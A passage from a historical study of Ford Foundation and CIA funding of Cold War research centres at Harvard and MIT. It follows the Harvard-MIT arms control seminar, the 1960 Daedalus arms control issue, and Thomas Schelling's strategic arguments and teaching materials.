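McGeorge Bundy, the dean of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences and a future president of the Ford Foundation, revived it early in 1956. He assembled a small group of professors, whose report dealt only with a new center. Gwertzman's *Bowie Will Head New International Center*, a student newspaper story of May 1957, names two professors at the university who had already called for one: Rupert Emerson, a political scientist, and Edward Mason, who ran the Graduate School of Public Administration. Bundy also knew that the foundation that had paid for the review might pay to carry out its recommendations. It would have been odd for him not to consider that, and normal for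 him to talk with a Ford officer in 1956.

In 1957 Mason went to Washington to recruit Bowie, who agreed and resigned from the State Department in May. Bowie had taught law at Harvard from 1945 to 1953 and had sat on the planning board of the National Security Council. Bundy told the newspaper that the center would deepen the training of government officials and help the social scientists on his faculty. He also hired Henry Kissinger as associate director.

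Ford made its grant in January 1958, about eight months after the announcement, so it was agreeing to a plan that Harvard had already made. The foundation could have given a private assurance earlier, given the Gaither committee's taste for informal dealings. However, the center opened a year later than its planned date of fall 1957. The delay suggests that Harvard did not have all the money it needed when it made the announcement, although Bowie may simply have wanted more time to hire people.

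By 1958 the subjects had changed. Bowie's founding charter, as Harvard's Center for International Affairs describes it, made military force and arms control one of five fields, and cultural differences were no longer a heading. Both changes came while Bundy and Bowie were in charge. This looks much more like selection than steering, since Harvard drew up a program with a large place for strategy and Ford chose to fund it. Ford's choice still mattered, because an officer who cared most about the subjects in the 1954 review could have asked what had happened to them.

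Hyland's own theory was that liberal foreign policy experts were out of favor in Washington under Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and wanted somewhere to wait for better times. That fits Bundy, who went to the White House in 1961, much better than Bowie, who had been working for Dulles until Harvard hired him.

### The CIA and MIT's center

On April 2, 1951, Max Millikan, an MIT economist who was then an assistant director of the CIA, sent the agency's director a list of projects that he wanted the Ford Foundation to support. Chaves found it among declassified CIA records. Millikan wanted:

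- research and training on regions that American universities had neglected, with Indonesia, India, Pakistan and Iraq among his examples;
- an assessment, region by region, of how far economic aid could win support for political democracy;
- histories of how foreign regions had reached their present stage of development;
- a detailed study of Soviet statistics by two or three qualified Americans.

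He reasoned that scholars could do this kind of basic work better from open sources, and that the government could then build on it in its own more practical studies.

Ford later did much of what Millikan asked. It opened an office in India in 1952 and others in Indonesia, Pakistan, Lebanon and Burma in 1953, and it paid for area studies on a large scale. But the Gaither committee had proposed training leaders for poor countries in 1949, two years before Millikan wrote, so he and the foundation may only have had the same ideas about what the country needed. His list also left out deterrence and nuclear strategy, which the Air Force was already paying RAND to study. If the CIA did influence Ford's program, the memo would explain a grant to study Indonesia much better than it would a professorship in strategy.

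A July 1953 memo in the same records, on propaganda among foreign students and intellectuals, argued that they distrusted governments, especially the American one, but not private American organizations. It named Ford as one of several routes worth exploring. The memo shows what an official hoped for, but it includes no reply from the foundation. Frances Stonor Saunders's history of the CIA's cultural programs describes a more direct connection through a three-man committee at Ford, led by the trustee John McCloy. According to Saunders, the agency had to consult this committee before using the foundation as a cover or a channel for money. Such a committee would have let Ford refuse requests, but Ford would have needed it only if the requests kept coming.

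Millikan left the CIA in 1952 to direct MIT's CENIS, which took money from both the agency and the Ford Foundation. The CIA's support lasted until the mid-1960s. Hauptmann includes CENIS among the research centers that belonged to a university but got very little of their money from it.

Mixed funding makes influence hard to trace. Suppose an MIT economist spends half the year on a secret study of Soviet industry under a CIA contract and the other half on a book about India under a Ford grant. Each sponsor benefits from a full-time expert at half the price, and he will use what he learns on one project in the other. Even if no one at Ford had read the secret study, Ford would be helping the CIA because its grant helped keep him at MIT, and the CIA would be subsidizing the book in the same way.

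That is enough to reject any account that treats Ford's money at CENIS as simply private, but it is weak evidence about arms control. CENIS was best known in the 1950s for its work on communism and economic development, and it joined Harvard in the arms control seminar only in 1960. To connect the CIA with the theory of strategic stability, one would need to know who paid the seminar's participants.

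### Servant of the state or independent patron?

In *Foundations of the American Century* (2012), which also covers Rockefeller and Carnegie, the political scientist Inderjeet Parmar argues that Ford served state policy. He says the foundations presented themselves as independent and nonpolitical while building networks of scholars and institutions that supported American power abroad. He relies heavily on the foundations' own archives, where officers discussed how their programs could serve American interests, and on the careers of trustees and officers who moved between foundations, universities and government. Chaves adds the CIA memos and reaches a similar conclusion. Science for the People's *Ford Foundation and Social Control* goes further, claiming that Ford set out to control the behavioral sciences through its funding to protect an American elite from unrest.

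Francis Sutton was the foundation officer who received the 1968 letter about extending the SADS grant. He retired in 1983, and according to Empire ADC's *Francis X. (Frank) Sutton papers, 1922-2012*, the foundation then kept him as a consultant to write the history of its international programs. His 1987 article on its early years draws on Ford's records and on what he knew of the people. He describes a less disciplined foundation than Parmar does, with presidents, trustees and officers who often disagreed about its purpose. Such a foundation would have had trouble keeping its grantees to a political program, and Sutton's defenders can point to how much freedom the grantees had. But Sutton was writing about his own colleagues with the foundation's support.

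Other defenders of the foundation accept that Ford and the State Department wanted the same things but deny that the two worked together. Chaves is not persuaded, and Ford's cooperation with the CIA is a serious problem for this argument. Ford's dealings with universities are better evidence for it.

In 1950, for example, Ford gave the University of California at Berkeley $300,000 for behavioral science without waiting for an application. Ford had chosen the subject itself, as a critic would expect. Berkeley then spent none of the money for eight years. Berelson told the chancellor, Clark Kerr, that it would be embarrassing for the university to have to report this, but Ford did not take the money back. When Berkeley finally began to spend it in 1958, an administrator warned the director of its social science institute to be ready to defend which projects he counted as "behavioral." The director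 could satisfy Ford by choosing different projects, but he could also do so by describing the same ones differently, which would not have changed any research.

The largest behavioral sciences grant strayed even further from its sponsor's plan. Ford spent $10.35 million on a center in California where scholars from different disciplines could spend time together. Berelson wanted it to be "a seminal spearhead of new developments." Its first director, Ralph Tyler, let the fellows do their own work, and it became what Berelson called "a kind of retreat." Berelson told an interviewer in 1972 that the center had been "disappointing though very successful."

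These cases are evidence against the view that Ford's officers could decide what scholars would write. They are weaker evidence against Parmar's argument, because a foundation can serve a government's purposes by helping people who already share them. At the CFIA, Bundy and Bowie needed no instruction to take American foreign policy seriously, and Ford paid for a center whose director had helped make that policy. Parmar's argument is strongest in explaining why Ford and the people it supported agreed so easily. It explains much less well why those people chose to study stability and arms control. In the known record of the CFIA's founding, the closest Ford came to suggesting what Harvard should study was its 1953 offer, which concerned the behavioral sciences.

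## The Harvard-MIT arms control seminar in its members' records and recollections

From the autumn of 1960, professors from Harvard and MIT met every other Monday night in term to talk about arms control. Harvard's CFIA and MIT's CENIS ran the Cambridge seminar together. Both centers had Ford money, so the seminar is a good test of the common claim that Ford paid for the founding of arms control. The best short description of the seminar is a letter Thomas Schelling wrote to the Pentagon in January 1966 to get permission for a guest. Schelling, an economist, had come to the CFIA in 1959 after a stay at RAND.

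### Every other Monday

Schelling (1966) told John S. Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, that the two centers had sponsored the seminar for a little over five years. The members were professors at the two universities, with some visiting fellows and research associates and a very few people from private companies near Boston. A junior faculty member usually took minutes and sent them to the members. Everything was off the record. Schelling supposed that at least half the members advised some part of the defense establishment.

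If the universities taught for about thirty weeks a year, the seminar met about 15 times a year, or around 80 times before Schelling wrote his letter. Under its rules, a professor who advised the Air Force could criticize its plans without being quoted in the newspapers, and a visiting official could try out an idea that his department hadn't approved. Members could use the minutes to pick up an argument two weeks later, but outsiders had no way to follow it.

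In the first term, Schelling and Morton Halperin, a young political scientist, brought in chapters of a book they were writing on arms control. This account comes from *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control*, a tribute in the Harvard center's own magazine, Epicenter, by the historian David Atkinson, who interviewed Schelling in 2005. Schelling and Halperin could revise each chapter after hearing the objections. Several of the critics were about to join the Kennedy administration, so they knew the argument before the book came out. One of them, the law professor Abram Chayes, was already campaigning for Kennedy. The Harvard Crimson's *Chayes Advises Arms Negotiations, Imaginative Aid to Poorer Nations* (October 1960) describes him as one of Kennedy's top advisers, urging more American initiative on arms control.

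Schelling and Atkinson between them name nine regular members:

| Member | Field | Post in 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Schelling | Economics | Harvard, at the CFIA |
| Carl Kaysen | Economics | Harvard |
| Henry Rowen | Economics | RAND |
| Walt Rostow | Economic history | MIT, at CENIS |
| Robert Bowie | Law | Director of the CFIA |
| Abram Chayes | Law | Harvard |
| John McNaughton | Law | Harvard |
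| McGeorge Bundy | Government | Dean at Harvard |
| Morton Halperin | Political science | The CFIA |

None of the nine people in the table was a physicist, which is surprising for a seminar on nuclear weapons. But Atkinson chose people who later took office, so the table is a poor guide to who usually came. Several MIT physicists had spent the previous summer working on the same subject, and at least one of them probably attended a Monday night session. Schelling mentions one physicist as a guest speaker, Charles Herzfeld, who by 1966 was running the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

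Schelling also told Foster that the members had broadened their definition of arms control over the years to include strategic and alliance problems. Ford may have had no part in this, since the change moved the seminar toward what its Harvard hosts already studied. The student journalist Jones, in *Harvard's International Affairs Center*, quotes Schelling's recollection that three of the center's first four senior professors (Bowie, Henry Kissinger and Schelling) had concentrated on Atlantic problems, diplomacy and Eastern Europe.

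The Harvard Crimson reported in December 1974 that five of the seminar's faculty members, including Schelling, thought nuclear war was likely within 25 years unless the superpowers gave up the arms race.

### From disarmament groups to a summer study

Scientists around Boston had been meeting about disarmament for roughly two years before the seminar began. In July 1957 an international group of scientists held a conference on the dangers of nuclear weapons in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Boyd (2022), in *From the Archives*, recounts that two participants in the Pugwash movement, Eugene Rabinowitch and the physicist Leo Szilard, encouraged the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society based in Boston, to take up the work in 1958. The Academy set up a project on the technical problems of limiting arms, which ran until 1962. Participants included the physicists Hans Bethe and Victor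 Weisskopf and the Harvard chemist Paul Doty.

The historian Benjamin Wilson thinks this local history affected the ideas. In the abstract of his talk *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability* (2014), he places the early arms controllers in a community of disarmament advocates, mostly in the Boston area, and argues that arms control wasn't simply a response to new weapons or Cold War politics. In his dissertation, *Insiders and outsiders* (2014), he describes how these advocates mixed with deterrence theorists, and how they at first disagreed about what "stability" meant. The strategic analysts wanted a standing balance of deterrent forces. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who specialized in control systems, wanted to correct the arms race continually through feedback, much as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature.

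These groups had very little to read about limiting arms. Wiesner complained in the foreword to *Arms Control* (1960) that even the secret literature contained little on the subject, although military journals and newspaper leaks supplied plenty about the weapons. *Arms Control* was a special issue of the Academy's journal, *Daedalus*, and was meant to fill the gap.

The issue grew out of an article by Szilard. Weisskopf showed a draft to Gerald Holton, the editor of *Daedalus*, who decided to give the next available number to arms control. Holton (1960) wrote to Szilard on May 25 that most of the articles were already in hand, some in rough form. Five days earlier, most of the authors had begun a two-day closed conference at the Academy to discuss the drafts with about forty other people. Two of the ten members of the guest editorial board, Bowie and Kissinger, came from the CFIA. Five more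 came from elsewhere at Harvard, from MIT, or from both: Wiesner; Donald Brennan, a mathematician; Bernard Feld, a physicist; John Edsall, a biochemist; and Louis Sohn, an international lawyer. The other three were the journal's managing editor, a political scientist from Columbia, and Holton himself.

The Academy's summer study followed, with meetings through the summer and fall of 1960 at Endicott House, an MIT estate outside Boston. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon, in *Endless Summer* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), lists Wiesner, Feld, Weisskopf, Bethe, Brennan and Sohn among the participants, along with Schelling, Halperin and Rowen. So physicists and economists were certainly arguing in the same room by that summer. Krepon also quotes from a cheaply printed volume of the participants' notes and short papers, which few people have seen.

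Schelling said that an arms race may have no limit if each side builds weapons for striking first, because every addition makes the other side less safe, but that it may level off if each builds weapons for striking back. He therefore thought it less useful to ask how many weapons would be ideal than to ask whether the two governments could agree to slow the race and try to understand each other's programs.

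An economist and Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, found different reasons to think that governments could limit an arms race before agreeing on a detailed treaty. Fisher pointed out that laws against disorderly conduct are deliberately vague and work better for it. Similarly, he argued, a country that consistently held back from some military practice could create a norm without writing it down, and if most countries did the same, the norm might become custom.

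Another participant, John Phelps, warned that complete disarmament might lead to a situation "over which we would have little control." He preferred to stabilize deterrence through arms control. He made this argument before the Cambridge seminar began, at a meeting that the Academy ran and that had grown out of disarmament groups. The seminar therefore can't have been where its members first turned away from disarmament, whatever Ford did for arms control later.

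Krepon traces both Schelling and Halperin's book and Brennan's 1961 collection of the *Daedalus* essays to the summer study. This is at most partly right for the essays, since Holton had most of the drafts in May. The authors may have revised them after the summer's discussions, but they had already chosen their subjects.

### Where Ford's money came in

Holton thanked the Johnson Foundation of Racine, Wisconsin, for making "this whole enterprise possible," meaning both the May conference and the *Daedalus* issue. He said that without its quick decision the editors might have missed their chance. He did not thank Ford. The Johnson Foundation, created by the family behind the Johnson wax company, was much smaller than Ford, but the editors did not need a foundation of Ford's size to fund one conference and one journal issue.

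It is less clear who paid for the summer study. The Academy organized it and MIT provided the house. The Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation in New York, published two books from it: *Strategy and arms control* (Schelling and Halperin, 1961) and *Arms reduction* (Frisch, 1961), a collection edited by the MIT physicist David Frisch. The Fund may well have paid for the meetings too, but publishing the books doesn't prove that it did. The title page of *Strategy and arms control* describes the book as a product of the Academy's summer study, written under the auspices of the CFIA.

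Ford's connection to the seminar was through the CFIA. Its 1958 grant provided $20,000 a year, which helped with running costs through the seminar's first two or three years. According to Jones, the center's budget in 1958-59 was $129,000, so Ford's $20,000 would have been about 15 percent of it. The largest contributor that year was Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, with $56,000. If one of the two professorships that Ford had partly endowed also helped pay Schelling's salary, Ford contributed more to the seminar than these figures suggest.

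Ford's share of the center's budget grew to just over half by 1965-66, when $515,000 of the $995,000 total came from Ford's $12.5 million grant to Harvard. Schelling told Jones that this was almost as much as Ford had been giving before, and that the grant simply kept the existing programs going for five more years. Federal contracts, which the center had not taken until about 1963, brought in another $204,000. The university supplied only office space and maintenance.

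The Ford Foundation funded MIT's Center for International Studies (CENIS), as did the CIA until the mid-1960s. The center had an Arms Control Project by May 1963, when it issued *A selected bibliography on arms control and related problems*, but it isn't clear who paid for the project. Atkinson credits Schelling and Halperin's work to the combined resources of Harvard, MIT and Ford, and does not mention a separate grant for the seminar.

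| Activity | Date | Main backers | Ford's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Daedalus* conference and issue | 1960 | Johnson Foundation | None acknowledged |
| Summer study | 1960 | Academy as organizer; payer uncertain | None established |
| *Strategy and Arms Control* | 1961 | Twentieth Century Fund as publisher; CFIA | Indirect, through the CFIA |
| Cambridge seminar | From 1960 | CFIA and CENIS | Indirect, through both centers |
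| SADS | From 1963 | Ford | Direct |

A separate grant would have had little to pay for anyway. If thirty members ate a $5 dinner at each of 15 meetings a year, the food would cost $2,250, less than 2 percent of the center's first budget (these numbers are invented). The main expense was keeping the members in Cambridge, and most of them already had jobs at Harvard or MIT. Local scientists had also managed to meet without the seminar, as had people elsewhere. Engineering and Science's *Scorpions in a Bottle* (1961) describes a Carnegie program at Caltech that discussed the prospects for arms control in the same summer of 1960.

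The claim that Ford funded the founding of arms control is therefore wrong about the conference, the essays and probably the 1960 summer study, but partly right about the seminar, which depended on centers that Ford was helping to run. Ford's first known grant specifically for this circle's arms control work was for SADS in 1963. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Richard Leghorn and then Brennan, who were both at the May 1960 conference, had led that project before Doty took over and the money came.

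Other scholars also date the main period of foundation support later. Evangelista (2025), in *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States*, places the "Golden Age" of this collaboration in the 1970s and 1980s, after a period of secret government funding that lasted into the 1960s. Wilson likewise writes that the arms controllers first built a government agency and then turned to foundations to support major university centers. Neither account gives Ford much of a founding role, but both cover the whole country and could easily omit $20,000 a year at Harvard.

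Ford could still have influenced the seminar without founding it. Schelling thought foundation grants could constrain research much as government contracts did. He told Jones that expecting more money could inhibit an organization, even unconsciously, in its conclusions, its choice of research and the people it attracted. He was speaking generally and gave no example from his own center. He thought the $12.5 million grant had freed the center from financial pressure until 1970. By his reasoning, the seminar had more cause to worry about Ford's opinion in 1961 than in 1966.

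### Matthew Meselson's session

In 1966, Schelling wanted to have as a guest Riley Housewright, scientific director of Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons laboratory in Maryland. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, was organizing and planned to chair a session on February 28 about what arms control could do about chemical and biological weapons.

In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave decades later, Meselson recalls learning about biological weapons while working on arms control for the government, with a Top Secret clearance and another for nuclear weapons. He went to the CIA to ask what other countries were doing and found suspicions but very little firm knowledge. Then he visited Fort Detrick, where a colonel who had taught at Harvard Medical School showed him around. By the time of the session he also had a proposal to discuss, *A Proposal to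 Inhibit the Development of Biological Weapons* (Meselson, 1965).

Schelling, the seminar's regular host, was a professor and couldn't summon a government scientist, so he wrote to the Pentagon five weeks before the session. He assured Foster that the discussions were confidential, mentioned members and speakers whom Foster would know as colleagues, and suggested that Housewright would benefit professionally from coming. His estimate that half the members advised the defense establishment may be accurate, but it was also meant to reassure Foster, which gave Schelling a reason not to make it too low.

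The list of Meselson's letters in Meselson Archive's *1966* includes no reply from Foster, and it is unclear whether Housewright attended. His attendance could be checked in Harvard and MIT's *Joint Arms Control Seminar Minutes (Meselson)* (1966), a ten-page document in the papers of James Watson, the codiscoverer of the structure of DNA, who was then at Harvard. Watson may have attended the meeting himself, or someone may have sent him the minutes.

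Meselson worked mainly on two projects for the rest of 1966, though the session did not necessarily prompt either. One was a way to detect field tests of biological weapons, which he discussed with colleagues abroad, partly through Pugwash. The other was a petition to President Johnson, which he organized with John Edsall, who had led the Academy's committee on arms limitation in 1960. In their appeal to scientists, Edsall and Meselson (1966) set a deadline of October 31 and listed first signers at Harvard, Yale, Stanford and Wisconsin. Kramer (1966), in *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers*, reported in December that they had more than 5,000 signatures. The signers asked Johnson to stop using chemical weapons in Vietnam, where American forces were spraying crops, and to renounce the first use of chemical and biological weapons.

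But both projects had started before the session. On January 4, Meselson wrote to the government's arms control agency about detecting field tests, and two days later Edsall wrote to another scientist about the petition. Of the 27 letters in the archive's list for that year, only Schelling's is about the seminar. The session may have sharpened Meselson's arguments or brought him some signatures, but it can't have given him the idea for either project.

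He also did his later work on these weapons largely through the Academy. American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI* records that he and Doty reported to the Academy's members in November 1969 on a conference about chemical and biological warfare. Ford did not support him by name until the second half of the 1970s, when he chaired an Academy committee on chemical weapons. The committee's money came from Ford, the Johnson Foundation and a Harvard program on science and international affairs, according to American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RGXXI*.

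In 1966 Housewright could attend the seminar only with the Pentagon's approval. Foster could have kept him away by saying no or by not answering. Schelling and Meselson did not need to ask Ford about the subject, the chairman or the guest, and the center's Ford money was already secure.

### Whose memories survive

Schelling wrote the letter to Foster, talked to Jones, gave another interview in 1970 and told Atkinson about the seminar in 2005. Much of the public record of the seminar therefore comes from one man over about forty years, and agreement among these accounts is mostly evidence that he was consistent.

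He tended to remember successes. He told Atkinson that Kennedy's officials had the book within two weeks of the inauguration. In 1970 he credited the center's circle with contributing to the "hot line," a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, and with delaying missile defense. Any of these claims may be true. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences makes a comparable claim for its own part. Its *Arms Control Projects* says that Kennedy called the *Daedalus* issue the "Bible" on the subject.

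Hostile sources correct for this less than one would hope. The Harvard Crimson published the 1970 interview in an attack on the CFIA, treating the center's arms control work as a way to preserve American power and keep conventional war available as an option. The writer had no reason to play down Schelling's influence, because the center would hardly have been worth attacking if it had none.

The center's members could be frank about failures outside the seminar. Bowie had hoped that leading officials from many countries would spend a year at Harvard as visiting fellows and go home to change policy. Edward Mason, another of the original senior members, told Jones that this goal had been "chimerical." Nobody has publicly judged the seminar as harshly. It may have had no comparable failure, or its members may have found it harder to criticize discussions they had enjoyed.

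Institutional recollections also misattribute some events. Atkinson calls the 1960 meetings the "Harvard-MIT" summer study, but the title page of the resulting book credits the Academy. The slip is understandable because many of the same people were involved, but it credits the two Ford-supported centers with another institution's event.

Minutes would be better evidence than any of these recollections. Members received copies of most minutes, so more may survive in professors' papers. The ten pages in Watson's file are a very small sample of the some 80 meetings held by early 1966, and of the perhaps 200 held by the end of 1974 if the schedule stayed the same. They are also unlikely to be typical, because most sessions were not about germs.

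### Who was missing

All nine members in the table were men. Holton thanked 33 people by name for helping at the May 1960 conference or commenting on the papers, and apparently only one of them, Betty Goetz, was a woman. Otherwise women appear in these sources mostly as staff, including two who worked on the production of *Daedalus*. Josephine Brewer, an Academy employee, saved several sketches from the summer study, including one dated July 12, 1960, and Boyd describes how Brewer's family later gave them to the Academy. A woman may have taken part in the seminar without anyone mentioning her, but no one who wrote about it seems to have considered the question.

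Schelling told Foster that most of the seminar's participants, but not all, were American citizens, and the others were probably visiting fellows and research associates. Holton, by contrast, wanted the *Daedalus* authors to represent American points of view, reasoning that any treaty would have to satisfy American policy advisers and the Senate. In May he had planned to include comments from the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, the United Nations secretary-general Dag Hammarskjöld and several Soviet figures, but he put off the foreign comments until the following issue. Szilard, a Hungarian-born American citizen, had inspired the issue but had no article in it. In September Holton turned down another of his manuscripts, explaining that the journal worked about a year ahead.

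The seminar's break with advocates of disarmament was less sharp than its membership might suggest. Daedalus printed the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's case for unilateral disarmament alongside articles by Schelling and Kissinger, and the Harvard sociologist David Riesman took part in the May conference. A year later, the letterhead of the Committee of Correspondence's *Berlin* (1961), a newsletter critical of American policy, listed Fromm, Riesman and the Harvard historian H. Stuart Hughes. Riesman and Hughes worked within walking distance of the CFIA, but neither Schelling nor Atkinson mentions them as members of the seminar. So few names are on record that this is weak evidence that anyone kept them out.

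The two camps did debate in public. The Harvard Crimson's *Panelists Debate Merits of Disarmament Policy* reports that at a Harvard panel in February 1961, both Schelling and Kissinger denied that disarmament would remove the risk of war, and Kissinger objected to moral indignation as a substitute for precise thought. The panel gave their opponents a hearing, but not the chance to read draft chapters with people about to enter the White House. Wilson told the Harvard Gazette that the arms controllers closed off more radical change. If he is right, their opponents' absence from the Monday night seminars may have mattered more than anything said in public debate.

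The critics took up biological and chemical weapons before the seminar did. In September 1960 the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, published *Unilateral Steps Toward Disarmament*, part of which came from a working paper that rejected deterrence. Its proposals included converting the laboratories that developed biological and chemical poisons to constructive work. More than five years later, Meselson and Schelling invited the scientific director of one of those laboratories to Cambridge.

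## The published work: which questions and which methods

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin tried out the chapters of *Strategy and Arms Control* on the Cambridge seminar before publishing the book in 1961. They argued that even bitter enemies have a common interest in avoiding a nuclear war that neither wants, because both sides can lose it. A government can serve that interest both by improving its own forces and by cooperating with its enemy on military matters. Schelling and Halperin wrote that the purposes of arms control were to make war less likely, limit the damage if war came, and lower the cost of being ready for it.

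### What enemies have in common

Schelling had made much the same case in the Fall 1960 issue of *Daedalus*. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), a reprint of that essay, lists several interests that the United States and the Soviet Union shared unless one of them had already decided to attack. Both would gain from a smaller advantage from striking first and from fewer false alarms, and neither wanted a third country to drag it into a war. They might also save money on programs that canceled each other out.

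None of this required trust, and Schelling thought that pretending to trust each other might even keep the two governments from seeing what they had in common. He pointed to ancient despots who hated each other but exchanged hostages, drank from the same glass and swapped spies so that each could get reliable information.

The argument had some awkward consequences. Arms control could cost more than an arms race if it meant replacing cheap, exposed weapons with expensive, protected ones. Missiles accurate enough to hit a city but not another missile were safer, because nobody would be tempted to fire them first. Schelling compared two such forces to an exchange of hostages, and wrote that "inhumane" weapons "acquire virtue" in this way. He called this an anomaly and didn't discuss whether it was right to hold cities hostage.

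He said more about the practical difficulties. Someone has to work out whether a given weapon makes war more or less likely, and the answer can change within a year. A reconnaissance satellite might warn a country of an attack or supply the attacker with targets. Small agreements are also likely to favor one side. A large package can balance one side's gains against the other's, but it is harder to analyze.

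Schelling therefore put some of his hopes in restraint without a treaty. His example was nuclear testing, which the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped while they negotiated, without signing anything. Each expected that if it tested again, the other would too. He counted this as real arms control and asked who could say that it wouldn't last. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

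### Surprise attack as a game

In a 1958 paper for RAND, "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack," Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

Two governments with nuclear missiles can be in the same position. In the table below, the first number in each pair is the outcome's value to us and the second is its value to them. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

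| | They wait | They attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposed missiles:** we wait | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| **Exposed missiles:** we attack | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |
| **Protected missiles:** we wait | 10, 10 | 2, 4 |
| **Protected missiles:** we attack | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |

When missiles are exposed, a government that is sure the other will wait should also wait, since 10 is better than 7. If it is sure the other will attack, it should attack, since 3 is better than 0. If it is unsure, the choice depends on how likely an attack seems. Waiting and attacking are worth the same on average when the chance of an attack is 50 percent. At 40 percent, waiting is worth 6 and attacking 5.4, while at 60 percent, waiting is worth 4 and attacking 4.6.

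Suppose that each government sees a 10 percent chance that the other will attack out of panic or by mistake. That makes each slightly more likely to attack first, and each knows this about the other. If every percentage point added to a government's estimate makes it 0.9 points more likely to attack, the estimates climb from 10 percent to 19, then to 27, and pass 50 percent at the seventh step. Attacking is then the better choice for both, even though neither wanted a war and only their expectations of each other have changed.

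If both governments put their missiles in silos, attacking first gains less and waiting is less dangerous, so waiting is better until the chance of an attack reaches about 86 percent. A government with protected missiles can also take time to check whether a radar warning is real. If each extra point of fear now adds only half a point to its readiness to attack, the estimates rise from 10 percent to 15, then 17.5, and never pass 20.

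Putting even one country's missiles in silos would help both countries. If only the United States protected its missiles, it could safely wait until the chance of attack reached 75 percent, and the Soviet Union could wait until it reached 67 percent, because the Soviets would gain less by shooting first. An American who accepted this reasoning could sensibly want Soviet missiles to be harder to destroy, though few people in the older disarmament tradition would have described the issue that way.

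The result depends on both governments preferring peace to a successful surprise attack. If one of them valued such an attack at 12, it would strike even if it felt perfectly safe. By the summer of 1961, writers on arms control often assumed that both sides wanted stability and made exposed first-strike weapons "the villains of the piece," as Pool (1961) noted in *On Escalation and Deterrence*, a paper from MIT's CENIS.

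### Twenty essays in *Daedalus*

Schelling's essay was one of 20 in the 1960 issue, which also had a foreword by Jerome Wiesner and a bibliography. The table sorts the essays by their titles and main subjects. Each page count runs from the start of one essay to the start of the next.

| Main subject | Essays | Number | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability and the arms race | Kahn on the hazards of the arms race; Schelling on reciprocal measures; Wiesner on comprehensive arms limits | 3 | 96 |
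| Inspection and enforcement | Teller on openness; Feld on inspection techniques; Sohn on adjudication and enforcement | 3 | 51 |
| Disarmament and a world without war | Fromm on unilateral disarmament; Brown on the tasks of a world without war; Larson on world law | 3 | 40 |
| Politics between countries | Frye on recent proposals; Doty on smaller powers; Barnett on China; Fox on political and diplomatic conditions | 4 | 64 |
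| Politics within countries | Boulding on domestic effects; Davis on recent policy making; Humphrey on government organization; Pool on public opinion | 4 | 63 |
| Ethics | None | 0 | 0 |
| General aims and military strategy | Brennan on goals; Bowie on basic requirements; Kissinger on limited war | 3 | 60 |

Politics was the largest subject, with eight essays and about a third of the pages. The editors asked Senator Hubert Humphrey how the government should organize itself for arms control. Their interests went beyond game theory, which a reader of Schelling alone could easily mistake for the field's origin.

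The three essays on stability averaged 32 pages, and the others about 16. Herman Kahn of RAND wrote the longest and Wiesner the second longest. The classification is partly a matter of judgment, because Wiesner's essay could also count as disarmament, which would leave stability with 60 pages and disarmament with 76. Erich Fromm's case for unilateral disarmament probably came closest to ethics. Donald Brennan, who drew up the table of contents, considered in his own essay what the same policy would preserve. He thought it might conceivably keep people alive but was unlikely to preserve their political system or standard of living.

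In his Daedalus foreword, Wiesner noted that nearly all the contributors had worked closely with the military or political side of the American government during the 1950s. He had worked on defense himself for about fifteen years and had watched the Soviet Union match each American advance. He wrote that both countries were now racing against themselves. The Americans, for example, had to start work on countering each new weapon they invented because the Soviets would soon have one like it.

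### What Schelling assigned

In the spring of 1960 Schelling taught a Harvard seminar called Economics and National Security. Two graduate students officially registered, and 14 did the following year, according to Economics in the Rear-view Mirror's *Harvard. Course Outline and Readings for Economics and National Security. Schelling, 1960*. The reading list has about 90 entries, some of them optional. Ten are RAND papers and reports, and ten are by Schelling, including three of the RAND papers. Only one entry, a mimeographed essay by Schelling, carries the name of Harvard's CFIA.

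The course began with efficiency in military decisions, such as how to allocate weapons and compare the costs of different systems. It then covered game theory, war games, deterrence, recovery from a nuclear attack, and military budgets and pay. Students could read about a tank duel as a problem in game theory, or about which industries would matter most in a postwar American economy. Leo Szilard's "Disarmament and the Problem of Peace" was also on the list, but the papers around it were about how to threaten war, survive it or analyze it quantitatively.

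By the fall of 1963 Schelling was teaching an undergraduate course, Games and Strategy, that was less military. Economics in the Rear-view Mirror's *Harvard. Reading List and Final Exam for Games and Strategy. Schelling, 1963* includes articles on voting, fair division and a price war between taxi companies, the sociologist Erving Goffman's essay on saving face, and a short story by Mark Twain. Schelling also assigned long sections of books by Anatol Rapoport and Kenneth Boulding, both leading figures in peace research. So he was willing to assign critics of deterrence, though he seems to have used these two mainly for their models of conflict.

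One exam question concerned two companies, one selling vitamins and the other hormones, with some customers in common. Each company decided how much of its fixed advertising budget to spend on competing for those customers, and each followed a rule:

- The vitamin company spent nothing on competitive advertising if the hormone company put less than 20 percent of its budget into it. Otherwise it matched the hormone company's percentage.
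- The hormone company spent twice the vitamin company's percentage, up to a maximum of 50 percent.

If the vitamin company starts at 9 percent, the hormone company goes to 18. That is below 20, so the vitamin company drops to zero, and the hormone company follows. If the vitamin company starts at 12 percent, the hormone company goes to 24, the vitamin company matches it, and the hormone company doubles that to 48. Both end up at 50 percent. An initial difference of three percentage points decides whether there is no competition or as much as the rules allow.

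Schelling then asked the students to reinterpret the problem as two countries dividing their defense budgets between offensive and defensive weapons. The same arithmetic gives either no offensive weapons or an arms race that consumes half of each budget. A student could have earned full marks without ever having read anything about the Soviet Union. That was a reasonable way to examine a course in economic theory, but it also shows how little students needed to know about the countries to use the method.

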